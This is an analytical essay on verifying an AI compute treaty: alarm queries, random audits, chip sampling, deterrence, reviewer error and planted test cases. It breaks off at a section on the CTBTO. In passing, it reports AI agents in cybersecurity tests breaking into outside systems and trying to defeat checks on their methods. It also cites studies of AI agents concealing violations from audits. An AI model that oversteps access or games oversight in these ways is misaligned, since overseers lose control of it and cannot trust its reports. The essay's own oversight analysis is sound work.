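The reviewer first sends the operator a query, which should settle most alarms. If the query doesn't settle an alarm, the operator has to disclose more, such as job logs, code, or the data needed to re-run an hour of the declared work. If the alarm is still unresolved, inspectors visit the site to check the chips, cables and sensors, interview engineers and watch the workload run.

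Existing inspectorates have similar powers in reserve. According to NTI, a nuclear-security organisation, the IAEA carries out routine inspections to verify what states declare, and special inspections when it considers a state's information inadequate. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can request a surprise "challenge inspection" of a state they suspect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the same for data centres suspected of exceeding a compute threshold.

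The assumed average of 6 hours per alarm allows few visits. For example, the average is 6 hours if 90% of alarms end with a 3-hour query, 9% need 20 hours of disclosure and 1% need a visit that takes 150 hours of staff time. That makes about ten visits a month, which is fewer than the 11 violations that reviewers recognise and leaves none for sites that turn out to be innocent. Ten more visits a month would require about 13 more staff.

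Cankaya's design leaves some results ambiguous even though it gives the verifier much better evidence. Devices on the network cables send the verifier only hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of the traffic, and the operator keeps the data. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers that re-run the work. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator has failed the check. If the re-run gives a different result, the operator may have lied about the workload, or there may have been a technical fault. A disagreement between the computers trusted by each side also triggers an investigation. Cankaya doesn't specify what an investigation would involve, calling this partly a political question.

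He does insist that the procedure end by attributing the anomaly to either technical error or malice. His reason comes from a rule in cryptography: someone who wants to cheat secretly is deterred when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

A state that can blame a malfunction may never face the consequences of being caught. If half of the violations that reviewers confirm were ultimately judged "possibly a fault", the chance of being held responsible would fall from 56% to 28%.

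To tell honest errors from deliberate ones, the inspectorate first needs to know what honest faults look like. Cankaya calls for testing the system before deployment to identify typical false positives and their causes. Inspectors could then repeat the suspicious workload under observation. A faulty sensor should keep producing the mismatch until someone replaces it, so a mismatch that disappears whenever inspectors are present needs another explanation. Inspectors could also check whether the errors favour the operator, since a random fault should overstate the amount of permitted work about as often as it understates it.

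Some cases will stay unresolved individually but may be resolvable as a series. Cankaya proposes an agreed budget for faults in the sealed computers, because the verifier could deliberately trigger a fault to leak a bit of secret information. A similar budget could cover operators' unexplained mismatches. Suppose tests show that an honest site has two a month on average, and the budget is six. If mismatches occur independently, an honest site would exceed the budget by chance about once in 18 years. Among 100 honest sites, though, this would happen roughly every other month, so exceeding the budget should lead to a visit before any accusation.

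Evidence from American pollution control supports treating repeat cases more severely. The Environmental Protection Agency fines repeat offenders more and can designate a plant a high-priority violator. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) estimated from a model of plants and regulators that ending this escalation would raise pollution damage by 164% if total fines stayed the same. A treaty inspectorate probably could not fine anyone, but it could shorten the deadlines for an operator with a long list of unexplained faults, or skip the query and send inspectors at once.

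## Auditing records that raised no alarm

The 4 violations that the hypothetical monitor misses each month are among roughly 99,000 records that raised no alarm. A random audit has a poor chance of finding a violation that left only one record, but a good chance of finding a training run that lasted for weeks, because it left many.

### The odds against a long run

Suppose inspectors audit a fraction *f* of the unmarked records, choosing them by lot, and recognise a share *s* of the violations they examine. The chance that they both draw a given violating record and recognise it is *fs*, so it escapes with probability 1 − *fs*. If a violation leaves *k* records and each escapes independently of the others, the whole violation escapes with probability (1 − *fs*)^*k*. Therefore

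chance of catching the violation = 1 − (1 − *fs*)^*k*

Inspectors need to recognise only one record, because they then know where to look for the rest. The table shows the result when they audit 1% of records.

| Records the violation leaves | Reviewers recognise every violation | Reviewers recognise 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 30 | 26% | 19% |
| 300 | 95% | 88% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

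In the running example, 300 records cover less than two weeks of work by one group of 128 chips. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, that is about half a percent of a 10^25-operation run, which would leave about 54,000 records.

Auditing 1% of the example's unmarked records means examining 990 a month. At 6 hours each, that takes about 50 reviewers, on top of the 51 who handle the alarms. If the 4 missed violations each left only one record, those 50 people would find one about every three years.

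An inspectorate that worries mainly about large runs can audit far less than 1% of records. A state with a million declared chips would produce about 5.6 million hourly records a month. If reviewers recognise 70% of violations, the inspectorate would need to audit about 445 of those records a month to have a 95% chance of catching a 10^25 run by the time it ends. These audits would occupy 22 people, whereas the alarms from the same chips would occupy nearly 3,000. This is a strong argument for random audits if the assumptions behind the formula hold.

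### Where the formula can fail

The violator must not know in advance which records the inspectors will draw. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates firms that report on the fairness of their AI systems in twelve rounds, some of which an auditor checks. One simulated firm reads the audit schedule in advance, reports honestly in the rounds the auditor will check and inflates its figures in all the others, so the auditor never sees a discrepancy. Choosing the rounds at random does not help if the firm learns the choice beforehand, but if it knows only the odds, it risks being caught each time it files a false report.

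The safest time to choose which records to audit is after they exist. In Cankaya's design, the verifier chooses which hashes to check only after the operator has handed them over, so nobody can leak the selection while the workload is running. The operator will also want proof that the verifier chose at random and wasn't looking for trade secrets. Each side could submit a sealed random number, and the sum of the two would determine which records are checked.

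Inspectors also have to sample individual records, or small groups of them, rather than whole sites. If they saved travel by auditing every record at 1% of the sites, a run confined to one site would have a 99% chance of escaping the audit, however many records it left.

Auditing also works only if the records contain the evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) considers an audited party that writes its own records and can leave actions out. If it omits a violation, its log may look exactly as it would if the violation had never happened, so sampling that log will not find it. The paper proposes a second record, kept by someone outside the audited party's control, at a point that every relevant action must pass. In a data centre, that could be a meter on the power supply or a tap on the network cables. Cankaya's hashes stop an operator from rewriting a record later, but they do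 not cover traffic on a cable that has no tap.

The assumption that errors are independent from one record to the next is as doubtful for reviewers as it is for the monitor. If the disguise used throughout a run has a 30% chance of fooling every reviewer who sees it, a 1% audit catches a 300-record run 67% of the time, compared with 88% if the errors were independent. Auditing more records cannot raise the figure above 70%. Against such a disguise, the 22 reviewers in the million-chip example would have about a 69% chance of catching the run.

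Some hours of a run may also be easier to recognise than others. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) gives the general formula in its analysis of people who fake several of the features on which a classifier judges them. If faked item *j* has its own chance *p*ⱼ of detection, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

If reviewers can recognise a forbidden run only during its 3-hour start-up, a 300-record run is no easier to catch than a 3-record run, and a 1% audit finds it 3% of the time. Before relying on the formula, an inspectorate should find out which hours of a disguised run its reviewers can recognise.

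### What a clean sample proves

Most audits will find no violations, but that result still limits how common violations are likely to be. If a share *v* of the unmarked records are violations, a random sample of 300 contains none of them with probability (1 − *v*)^300, which is about 5% when *v* is 1%. A clean sample of 300 therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the share of violations, because a higher share would probably have put at least one in the sample.

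This assumes that reviewers recognise every violation in front of them. If they recognise 70%, the bound rises to about 1.4%.

One percent of the working hours of a million chips equals 10,000 chips running without a break, which is enough for a 10^25 run in a month. A clean monthly sample of 300 records can therefore just about rule out one run of that size, but it provides little evidence about smaller violations. If each of the example's 4 missed violations is a single record, inspectors would have to examine about 52,000 records a month to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one, which would take 2,600 reviewers.

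Random audits are even worse at measuring the monitor's miss rate, which is the share of all violations that it fails to mark (4 out of 20 in the example). Suppose inspectors audit 990 unmarked records, a month's work for 50 people, and find no violations. By the same 95% standard, the unmarked records could still contain up to about 300. Since the monitor caught 16, its miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 95%.

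Inspectors can estimate the monitor's detection rate with much less work by staging forbidden workloads themselves. If they stage 100 and the monitor raises an alarm on 80, it probably detects between 71% and 87% of workloads of that kind. The staged workloads have to be well hidden, as Kimpson's faulty monitor showed, and a violator with a new disguise may still escape detection more often than the test predicts.

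An inspectorate that wants to catch a cheat should focus its audits on the records most likely to hide a violation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this kind of risk-weighted sampling. Suppose 3 of the 4 missed violations fall among the tenth of unmarked records that came closest to raising an alarm. Using all 990 reviews on that tenth would select an average of 0.3 violations a month, compared with 0.04 if the reviews were spread evenly. But it would leave the other nine tenths unexamined, so some of the reviews should stay random, as with alarms.

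### Sampling chips instead of records

The idea of auditing a random sample of AI hardware goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In this proposal, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model in the chip's memory and stores a hash of it that the operator cannot change. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors check each sampled chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. The operator must then produce a transcript that explains each snapshot.

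Snapshots have to come at random times, since an operator who knew the schedule could swap in an innocent model just beforehand. One snapshot from a forbidden run is enough, so inspectors need to find only one of the chips that took part. With some of Shavit's symbols changed, the number of chips to inspect in each period is

*n* ≥ [ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *q*(1 − e^(−*gm*)))] × *m*/*T*

Here *P* is the desired chance of detection, *q* the share of the operator's chips that the run needs, *g* the number of snapshots per chip per day, *m* the number of days between inspection rounds and *T* the length of the run in days. The term 1 − e^(−*gm*) is the chance that a chip in the run has saved at least one snapshot since the last round. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and inspections are monthly, that chance is 95%.

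The result depends mostly on *q*. For an operator with 100,000 H100 chips, inspectors would need to make about 770 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10^25 operations within a month of its end. Catching a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take more than 24,000 inspections a year, because such a run fits on far fewer chips.

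Shavit also made one of the few estimates of how many inspectors such a treaty would need. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. That assumed rate is optimistic, because it allows less than an hour and a half per chip if inspectors have 120 working hours a month for the task. At 6 hours per chip, the inspectorate would need nearly 1,000 people, which is still modest for a global treaty.

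The estimate treats all the world's chips as one stock, in case a government splits a forbidden run among several firms.

The scheme also has gaps that more inspectors would not fill. Shavit leaves open how to catch an operator who fakes a transcript to match a snapshot. AI chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and the snapshot software cannot easily distinguish it from training. Shavit concludes that some chips would have to be exempt until someone solves this, and that the guarantee would cover only the chips an operator agrees to have monitored.

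Cankaya's later design keeps the random sampling but takes its evidence from the network cables, so neither side has to trust the chips. Neither design is ready for use. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The technical tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

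### Sampling projects inside a company

A more recent proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), uses records that companies could start keeping now. It would slow AI development by limiting how much of a company's compute goes into making models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from about two thirds to 20%, and more than half of the compute serves customers.

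Each company would log all its workloads, with the chip-hours used and details such as the user, the model and the data. For research jobs, the log would also include which AI agent started the job and which further jobs it launched. AI systems and people would then classify the work as "capabilities" or "non-capabilities". The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure.

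The company would draw those 30 projects at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it uses. Suppose the company has 200 projects and has mislabelled one that uses 10% of the compute. Drawing 30 projects with equal odds would include that project 15% of the time, while drawing in proportion to compute would include it 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). Splitting the project into fifty small ones would not help the company, because together they would still use 10% of the compute.

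A sample of 30 is much less likely to catch small amounts of cheating. If 1% of the compute is mislabelled, the sample has only a 26% chance of including any of it. These figures also assume that the auditor can recognise a mislabelled project from the evidence, which may not be possible if the evidence is a description written by the company.

Dean and Larsen argue that this baseline is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. That figure is an estimate for a proposed system, and the sample of 30 projects could not establish it alone. If none of the 30 were found to be mislabelled, the 95% upper bound on the mislabelled share would be nearly 10%. Lowering that bound to 6% would take 49 projects with none mislabelled. Two disclosures would supply 60 projects, but the samples could be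 combined only if the company behaved the same way in both periods.

If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, the error is nearly a third of the 20% allowed for capabilities work, which is a lot for a limit meant to slow development.

Under the strict classification rule, any work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. If a laboratory trained a model to admit ignorance and found that the model had also become better at mathematics, it would have to count that work against its limit. Auditors therefore don't have to judge motives, though Dean and Larsen acknowledge many edge cases.

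An earlier proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, tries to avoid classifying research as safety or capabilities. Companies would, for example, spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. The auditor would mainly check that the company had published the work. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would pay for all of that research and share the benefits with its competitors. Without publication, small auditing errors would matter. A company that secretly used a tenth of its safety compute for capabilities research would increase the compute available for that research by half, from 5% to 7.5% of its total.

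Both proposals cover companies that a government can punish. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to carry legal liability, perhaps as part of companies' financial reports, and expect executives would then check their figures more carefully. If they did, the audits would prevent some false reports that auditors would have missed.

### Deterrence and concealment

If a violator gains *G* by escaping and loses *L* when caught, the deterrence rule from cryptography requires that its chance of being caught, *p*, satisfy

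*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

The audit has an 88% chance of catching a 300-record run, which is enough to deter a violator even if the gain from the run is seven times the loss from being caught. The chance of catching a single record is only 0.7%, so the loss would have to be more than 140 times the gain to deter a violation that small.

Inspectors also choose how often to check. Avenhaus and Canty developed inspection games like Dresher's for nuclear safeguards. In these games, if inspectors always check, nobody cheats and the checks start to look like a waste of money, but if they stop checking, cheating becomes worthwhile again. When neither side can commit in advance, the equilibrium is for the inspector to check some of the time and the violator to cheat some of the time. A larger penalty then mostly lets inspectors check less often, because the rate of cheating depends on the inspector's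 own costs.

An inspectorate can escape this cycle by committing to an audit rate in advance. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* distinguishes an audit risk that everyone knows beforehand from the unknown risk in an inspection game. A treaty could fix the audit rate in its text and keep secret only which records are drawn. Member states would then find it harder to cut the auditors' budget after several quiet years.

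Violators can still hide their work better when inspectors commit to an audit rate. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyses random audits of an AI agent that can break a rule and then tamper with the evidence. The working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, shows that stronger auditing deters some violations but pushes the remaining violators to conceal more. As auditing increases, the share of violators caught can therefore fall.

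Suppose ten developers run forbidden projects and inspectors catch five. The inspectorate then doubles its audits. Six developers give up, and the other four hide their work so well that inspectors catch only one. Undetected projects have fallen from five to three, so the extra audits have helped. But the inspectorate sees only that its catches have fallen from five to one, which would also happen if all ten had carried on and nine had avoided detection.

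Gans and Holden's condition for deterring everyone can be written as

audit rate needed = largest value of (gain − cost of hiding) / (chance of detection after hiding × penalty)

where the violator chooses the method of hiding that makes the fraction largest. Take a gain of 10 and a penalty of 1,000. If the violator doesn't hide anything and reviewers recognise 70% of violations, auditing 1.4% of the time is enough. If spending 4 on concealment cuts recognition to 7%, the audit rate has to rise to 8.6%. If the same 4 buys complete erasure of the evidence, the denominator is zero and no audit rate or penalty will work.

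In the model, rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot learn before acting what will be audited, and the penalty can be as large as necessary. The last condition is reasonable for a company training its own AI agent, because the company writes the agent's objective. It will rarely hold between states, so a treaty inspectorate will have to audit more often than in the model's best case.

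Keeping the draw secret matters even when penalties are severe. Suppose a violator gains 10 from cheating, can pay 4 to find out whether an audit is coming, and cheats only when it is not. The violator comes out ahead on average unless inspectors audit at least 60% of the time. A larger penalty changes nothing, because such a violator never incurs it. Gans and Holden find more generally that if the agent can learn the draw, the audit rate must stay above some minimum, and that rare, severe audits are the most vulnerable to this kind of spying.

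The paper applies the model to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents already had the answers they were supposed to find, but had obtained them by unauthorised means. They expected a check on their methods and kept attacking other systems to find ways to defeat that check, although OpenAI's grading software did not perform one. The agents also had little to lose by continuing, since the worst they expected was disqualification and they would have gained nothing by stopping.

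States could face similar incentives near the end of a forbidden run. A government that expects the same punishment whether it stops or finishes has an incentive to finish. Gans and Holden show that credit for stopping can help where audits alone cannot, and a treaty could offer lighter consequences to a state that halts a run and reports it. But if the reward were too generous, a state might start a run just to collect it.

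An inspectorate with secret draws and credible penalties must still decide how to spread its audits over time. Suppose it can review 1,200 records a year at a site that claims to use half its chip-hours for training. One audit of 1,200 records would detect an error of about 3 percentage points in that claim, but only for the month it covers. Twelve monthly audits of 100 records would cover the year, but each could miss an error of nearly 10 points.

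Burnat and Davidson describe the same trade-off for auditors who follow a fixed schedule. They test two partial remedies. One is to reject any report based on too small a sample, and the other is to audit every later round once the auditor has seen a suspicious gap. Each fixes one of the two weaknesses, but neither stops a firm that knows the schedule from behaving well only on audit days. The inspectorate could keep the monthly audits, draw their dates in secret and reserve some of the 1,200 reviews for sites where an early sample looks wrong.

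## How often reviewers err, and when they share the monitor's mistakes

The audit figures so far are based on the assumption that reviewers recognise 70% of the violations they examine, whether or not the monitor detected them. That rate is doubtful for violations the monitor missed, because a disguise that gets past the monitor may well fool a person too.

Suppose every record passes both the monitor and a reviewer, and the inspectorate learns of a violation if either recognises it. The monitor misses 20% of violations and the reviewer misses 30%. If their errors are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. If the reviewer misses everything the monitor misses, and some other violations besides, both miss 20% and the inspectorate has paid for a second layer that finds nothing new. In general,

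share missed by both = monitor's miss rate × share of its misses that the reviewer also misses

An inspectorate needs to know the last term but cannot calculate it from the reviewer's overall miss rate of 30%. The term also determines how many auditors are needed for random audits, since auditors see only records that the monitor let through. In the earlier example of a state with a million chips, 22 auditors had a 95% chance of catching a 10^25-operation run by the time it ended. The table shows how many auditors would be needed for the same chance if their errors overlap with the monitor's.

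| Share of the monitor's misses that reviewers also miss | Violations missed by both | Auditors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent errors) | 6% | 22 |
| 60% | 12% | 39 |
| 90% | 18% | 156 |
| 100% | 20% | No number is enough |

Errors can overlap even if reviewers never see the monitor's score, because some violations are harder to recognise than others. Suppose half of all violations are crude and half are well hidden. The monitor misses 5% of the crude ones and 35% of the hidden ones, and the reviewer misses 10% and 50%. Their overall miss rates are 20% and 30%, but both miss the same violation 9% of the time, compared with 6% if their errors were independent.

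### Searching for something rare

Reviewers would spend nearly all their time on permitted work, and psychologists have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. In a similar experiment, Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had twenty volunteers search 1,400 displays of toys, fruit, clothing and birds for a tool.

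Experts are also prone to missing rare targets. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe gave specialists the same mammograms in ordinary clinical work and in a test where cancers were common. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, examines extremely rare targets using millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items. The table's figures for both tool searches come from Fleck and Mitroff, and its figures for the game come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

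| Search task | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in overlapping photographs | 7% (present in 50% of displays) | 30% (present in 1%) |
| Tools among everyday objects | 10% (present in 50%) | 31% (present in 2%) |
| Cancers in mammograms | 12% (test with many cancers) | 30% (clinical work) |
| Illegal items in a game | 8% (items appearing over 1% of the time) | 73% (under 0.15%) |

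In the running example, 1.6% of alarms are real violations, close to the rate in the rare conditions of the tool searches. About 0.004% of records that raised no alarm are violations, far below any rate in the table. If auditors recognised only 27% of violations, as the players did with the rarest items, the million-chip state would need 58 auditors instead of 22.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people could still tell them from non-targets about as well, but they demanded much more evidence before reporting one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average is probably lower.

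A reviewer who demands more evidence upholds fewer false alarms but misses more violations. That tradeoff may suit alarm review, where a mistaken finding can become an accusation against a major power. It suits random audits poorly, because the first step after a suspicion is only to query the operator.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned the right answer after every case. If an inspectorate tells its reviewers how each alarm turned out, the answer will be "permitted" more than 98 times in 100, which could make the reviewers even stricter.

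It is unclear how much of this applies to reading logs. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers took under three seconds per display, and many of their misses were slips of the hand, which someone who spends six hours on an alarm is unlikely to make. When the volunteers could correct their previous answer, they missed only 10% of the rarest targets, but later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage found that this option did not remove the effect of rarity. Fleck and Mitroff also cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy.

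Reviewers' expectations are more likely to carry over. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people 300 emails to handle and hid attacks among them at rates of 1%, 5% or 20%. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. As automation stops more attacks, people become worse at noticing those that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox". A better compute monitor would have the same effect on auditors, because it would leave fewer violations for them to find. A state could also exploit the effect by obeying the treaty for two years before cheating.

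### Trusting the monitor too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. An auditor who knows that a record raised no alarm may expect permitted work, read the log less carefully, and miss a violation that the monitor also missed. Reviewers who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may instead stop trusting the monitor and dismiss a real one.

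*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on people working with AI. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations.

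| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better | −0.54 |
| The same, where people alone were better | +0.46 |

People did better with AI than without it, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. The loss occurred mainly in tasks where people chose among fixed options (−0.27), as a reviewer does when classifying a record. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

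Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a study that used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people working with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and people working with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine.

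The results varied widely between experiments, and few of the tasks resembled an inspection. Still, they suggest giving reviewers questions that they can answer better than the classifier. A reviewer who looks at the same power readings as the classifier will probably do worse than it, and could reduce accuracy by overruling it. A reviewer is more likely to outperform the classifier by reading the code and questioning the engineers. Only three of the experiments split a task in advance between people and AI. On average, those pairs did slightly better than either partner alone (+0.22), but the difference was not statistically significant.

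### Can reviewers make a bad monitor look acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks human oversight can do harm even when the overseers work hard. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveys 40 such policies and argues that people cannot do the job the policies give them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing them. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes his warning against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to algorithmic harms.

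A compute treaty could easily run into this problem. A government could reassure its parliament by pointing to 51 reviewers who check every alarm, and few listeners would realise that those reviewers never see the 4 violations the monitor misses. The reviewers' presence might even weaken the case for funding a better monitor.

Research gives two reasons to question Green's claim that people cannot do the job of oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues found that a person and an AI system together can outperform either one alone when the person is the better of the two, so human oversight can be useful. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) changed how people worked and reduced the number of events they missed because the events were rare, so they treat these misses as a design problem.

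A treaty also differs from most of Green's cases. A welfare office can drop a bad algorithm and let its staff decide, but no staff could read the millions of records that a large state's chips would produce each month.

These replies do less to answer Green's point about legitimacy. An inspectorate that reports only how many reviewers it employs gives no reason to believe that they catch anything the monitor misses. To answer him, it would have to measure and publish the share of the monitor's misses that its reviewers catch.

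### Reviewers who read logs with AI

AI tools could let a small staff examine far more records. In the running example, auditing 1% of the unmarked records took 50 people, at 6 hours per record. If an AI system summarised the logs and cut the time to one hour per record, the same staff could audit 6%. The chance of catching a violation that leaves 30 records would then rise from 19% to 72%, provided that reviewers still recognised 70% of the violating records they examined.

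An AI reader trained on the same labelled examples as the monitor, or given only the monitor's data, would tend to describe the same disguised runs as ordinary work. A reviewer who saw only its summary would repeat the monitor's mistake. If the recognition rate fell to 7%, the chance of catching the 30-record violation would drop to 12%, which is lower than with slow, unaided reading. Reviewing six times faster is worthwhile only if the recognition rate stays above about 12%.

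Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar task in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. People reading full AI research logs with AI help fully identified only 17% of planted faults, though separate audits found different ones.

Operators could also write their logs to mislead a particular AI reader, especially if they can get a copy and practise on it. An inspectorate could limit the damage by using an AI reader from a different developer than the monitor's, and by having people read a random share of the logs without AI help. If the unaided readers find violations that the assisted ones miss, the AI reader is causing inspectors to overlook them.

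### Planting cases with known answers

Airports in many countries already plant test cases. Their X-ray machines sometimes insert a fictitious gun or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener is told afterwards that it was a test. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planting cases helps people find real targets. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. They found more of these Ts, with no increase in false alarms, when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T and were followed by feedback.

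However, the benefit was limited to the kinds of target that had been planted. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. The more often a letter appeared in the planted displays, the more its detection improved, and detection of a letter that never appeared in them did not improve at all. In a treaty, planting known disguises might help reviewers recognise those disguises but not new ones.

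Other results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting cases was no better than having two people screen each image.

If 990 unmarked records contain almost no violations, inspectors would have to add 110 records with planted violations to bring the share of violations to a tenth. At 6 hours each, reviewing the planted records would take more than five extra people. The records would also need believable registry entries and job logs, and someone would have to play the engineer when a reviewer asks questions.

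Planted cases might still be worth the money, because they are also the most direct way to measure how often reviewers miss what the monitor misses. Suppose inspectors stage 100 disguised workloads, the monitor misses 20, and the inspectors mix those 20 into the reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers miss 6, their errors look independent of the monitor's, but if they miss 15, they share most of the monitor's blind spots. Twenty cases give only a rough answer, since 6 misses out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 54%, so the inspectorate would have to repeat the test with new disguises each time.

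Known cases can also correct reviewers' judgements afterwards. Epping and colleagues ran an experiment in which 290 people sorted images of white blood cells, a fifth of them cancerous, on a medical labelling platform. Some people gave yes-or-no answers and others gave probabilities. With yes-or-no answers, groups of nine missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The researchers then used images with known answers to correct the probabilities, first for each person and then for the group, with the formula

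ln[*f*/(1 − *f*)] = *α* ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + *β*

Here *p* is the stated probability, *f* is the corrected one, and the known cases determine *α* and *β*. For example, if half the cases a group rates at 20% turn out to be cancerous, *α* = 1 and *β* = 1.39 would raise 20% to 50%. With this correction, groups missed only about 9% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of the healthy ones.

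Correcting individuals alone raised their miss rate to around 60%, so the group step was essential. Nine reviewers per record would be far too expensive for routine audits, but an inspectorate could use a panel for the few cases that might lead to an accusation.

### Hiding the monitor's score

A reviewer who has not seen the monitor's score cannot defer to it. The inspectorate could ask reviewers for a written judgement first, then reveal the score so that they can still use whatever the sensors picked up. This order follows from what Vaccaro and colleagues say about people relying too much on AI, although their analysis did not test it.

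Even if the number is hidden, knowing which pile a record came from can still bias reviewers. Mixing the 1,016 alarms with the 990 audited records would hide each record's source but cut the share of real violations in the pile from 1.6% to 0.8%. Reviewers would be less biased by the monitor but more likely to miss violations because they are rarer, so a mixed pile needs planted cases even more. Blind review is also slower, because a reviewer who doesn't know that the monitor flagged a sudden rise in power has to search the whole record.

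### A second reader or a second source

Two reviewers who each miss 30% of violations would together miss only 9% if their errors were independent. Epping and colleagues show how badly this can fail. In an earlier experiment that they reanalysed, cancerous cells made up 10% of the images and individuals missed 51% of them. Majority votes among seven people missed even more. If each reader recognises a violation with probability *p*, a majority of three recognises it with probability

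*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.7 this gives 78%, but for *p* = 0.4 it gives 35%. A vote is therefore more accurate than a single reader if each reader is usually right, but less accurate if each is usually wrong.

Audits would be safer if the inspectorate queried the operator whenever any reader was suspicious. Three independent readers who each recognise 40% of violations would then catch 78% between them, but the operator would also receive many more queries about permitted work. The inspectorate could then require a majority vote before reporting a breach.

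A second reader helps most when misses are random lapses. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, describe evidence that in a simple letter search, missing a target once made people no more likely to miss it when they saw the same display again. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that people missed some harder targets both times almost twice as often as chance would predict. A well-disguised training run is presumably more like the harder targets, because the operator designed it to mislead anyone who checks it.

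To detect such a run, the second reader needs different evidence from the first. One could read the job log while the other, without seeing it, checks the site's network traffic or re-runs an hour of the work. Re-running has the advantage of not relying on either reader to recognise a disguise. A second document from the same operator would add much less, since an operator prepared to fake a job log can make the request log agree with it.

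## What human review has added in existing monitoring systems

A nuclear test shakes the ground in many countries at once, so monitors can compare measurements that the testing state does not control. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna has compared such measurements since 1999, using automatic software and human analysts. It is the closest existing parallel to a compute inspectorate, and its staff have published counts of how often the analysts change the software's results.

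The treaty bans every nuclear explosion but is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 specific states, and nine of those ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia, are still missing, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Meanwhile, the CTBTO runs the monitoring network provisionally. It had certified 293 of 321 planned stations by the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

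### From tremors to a reviewed bulletin

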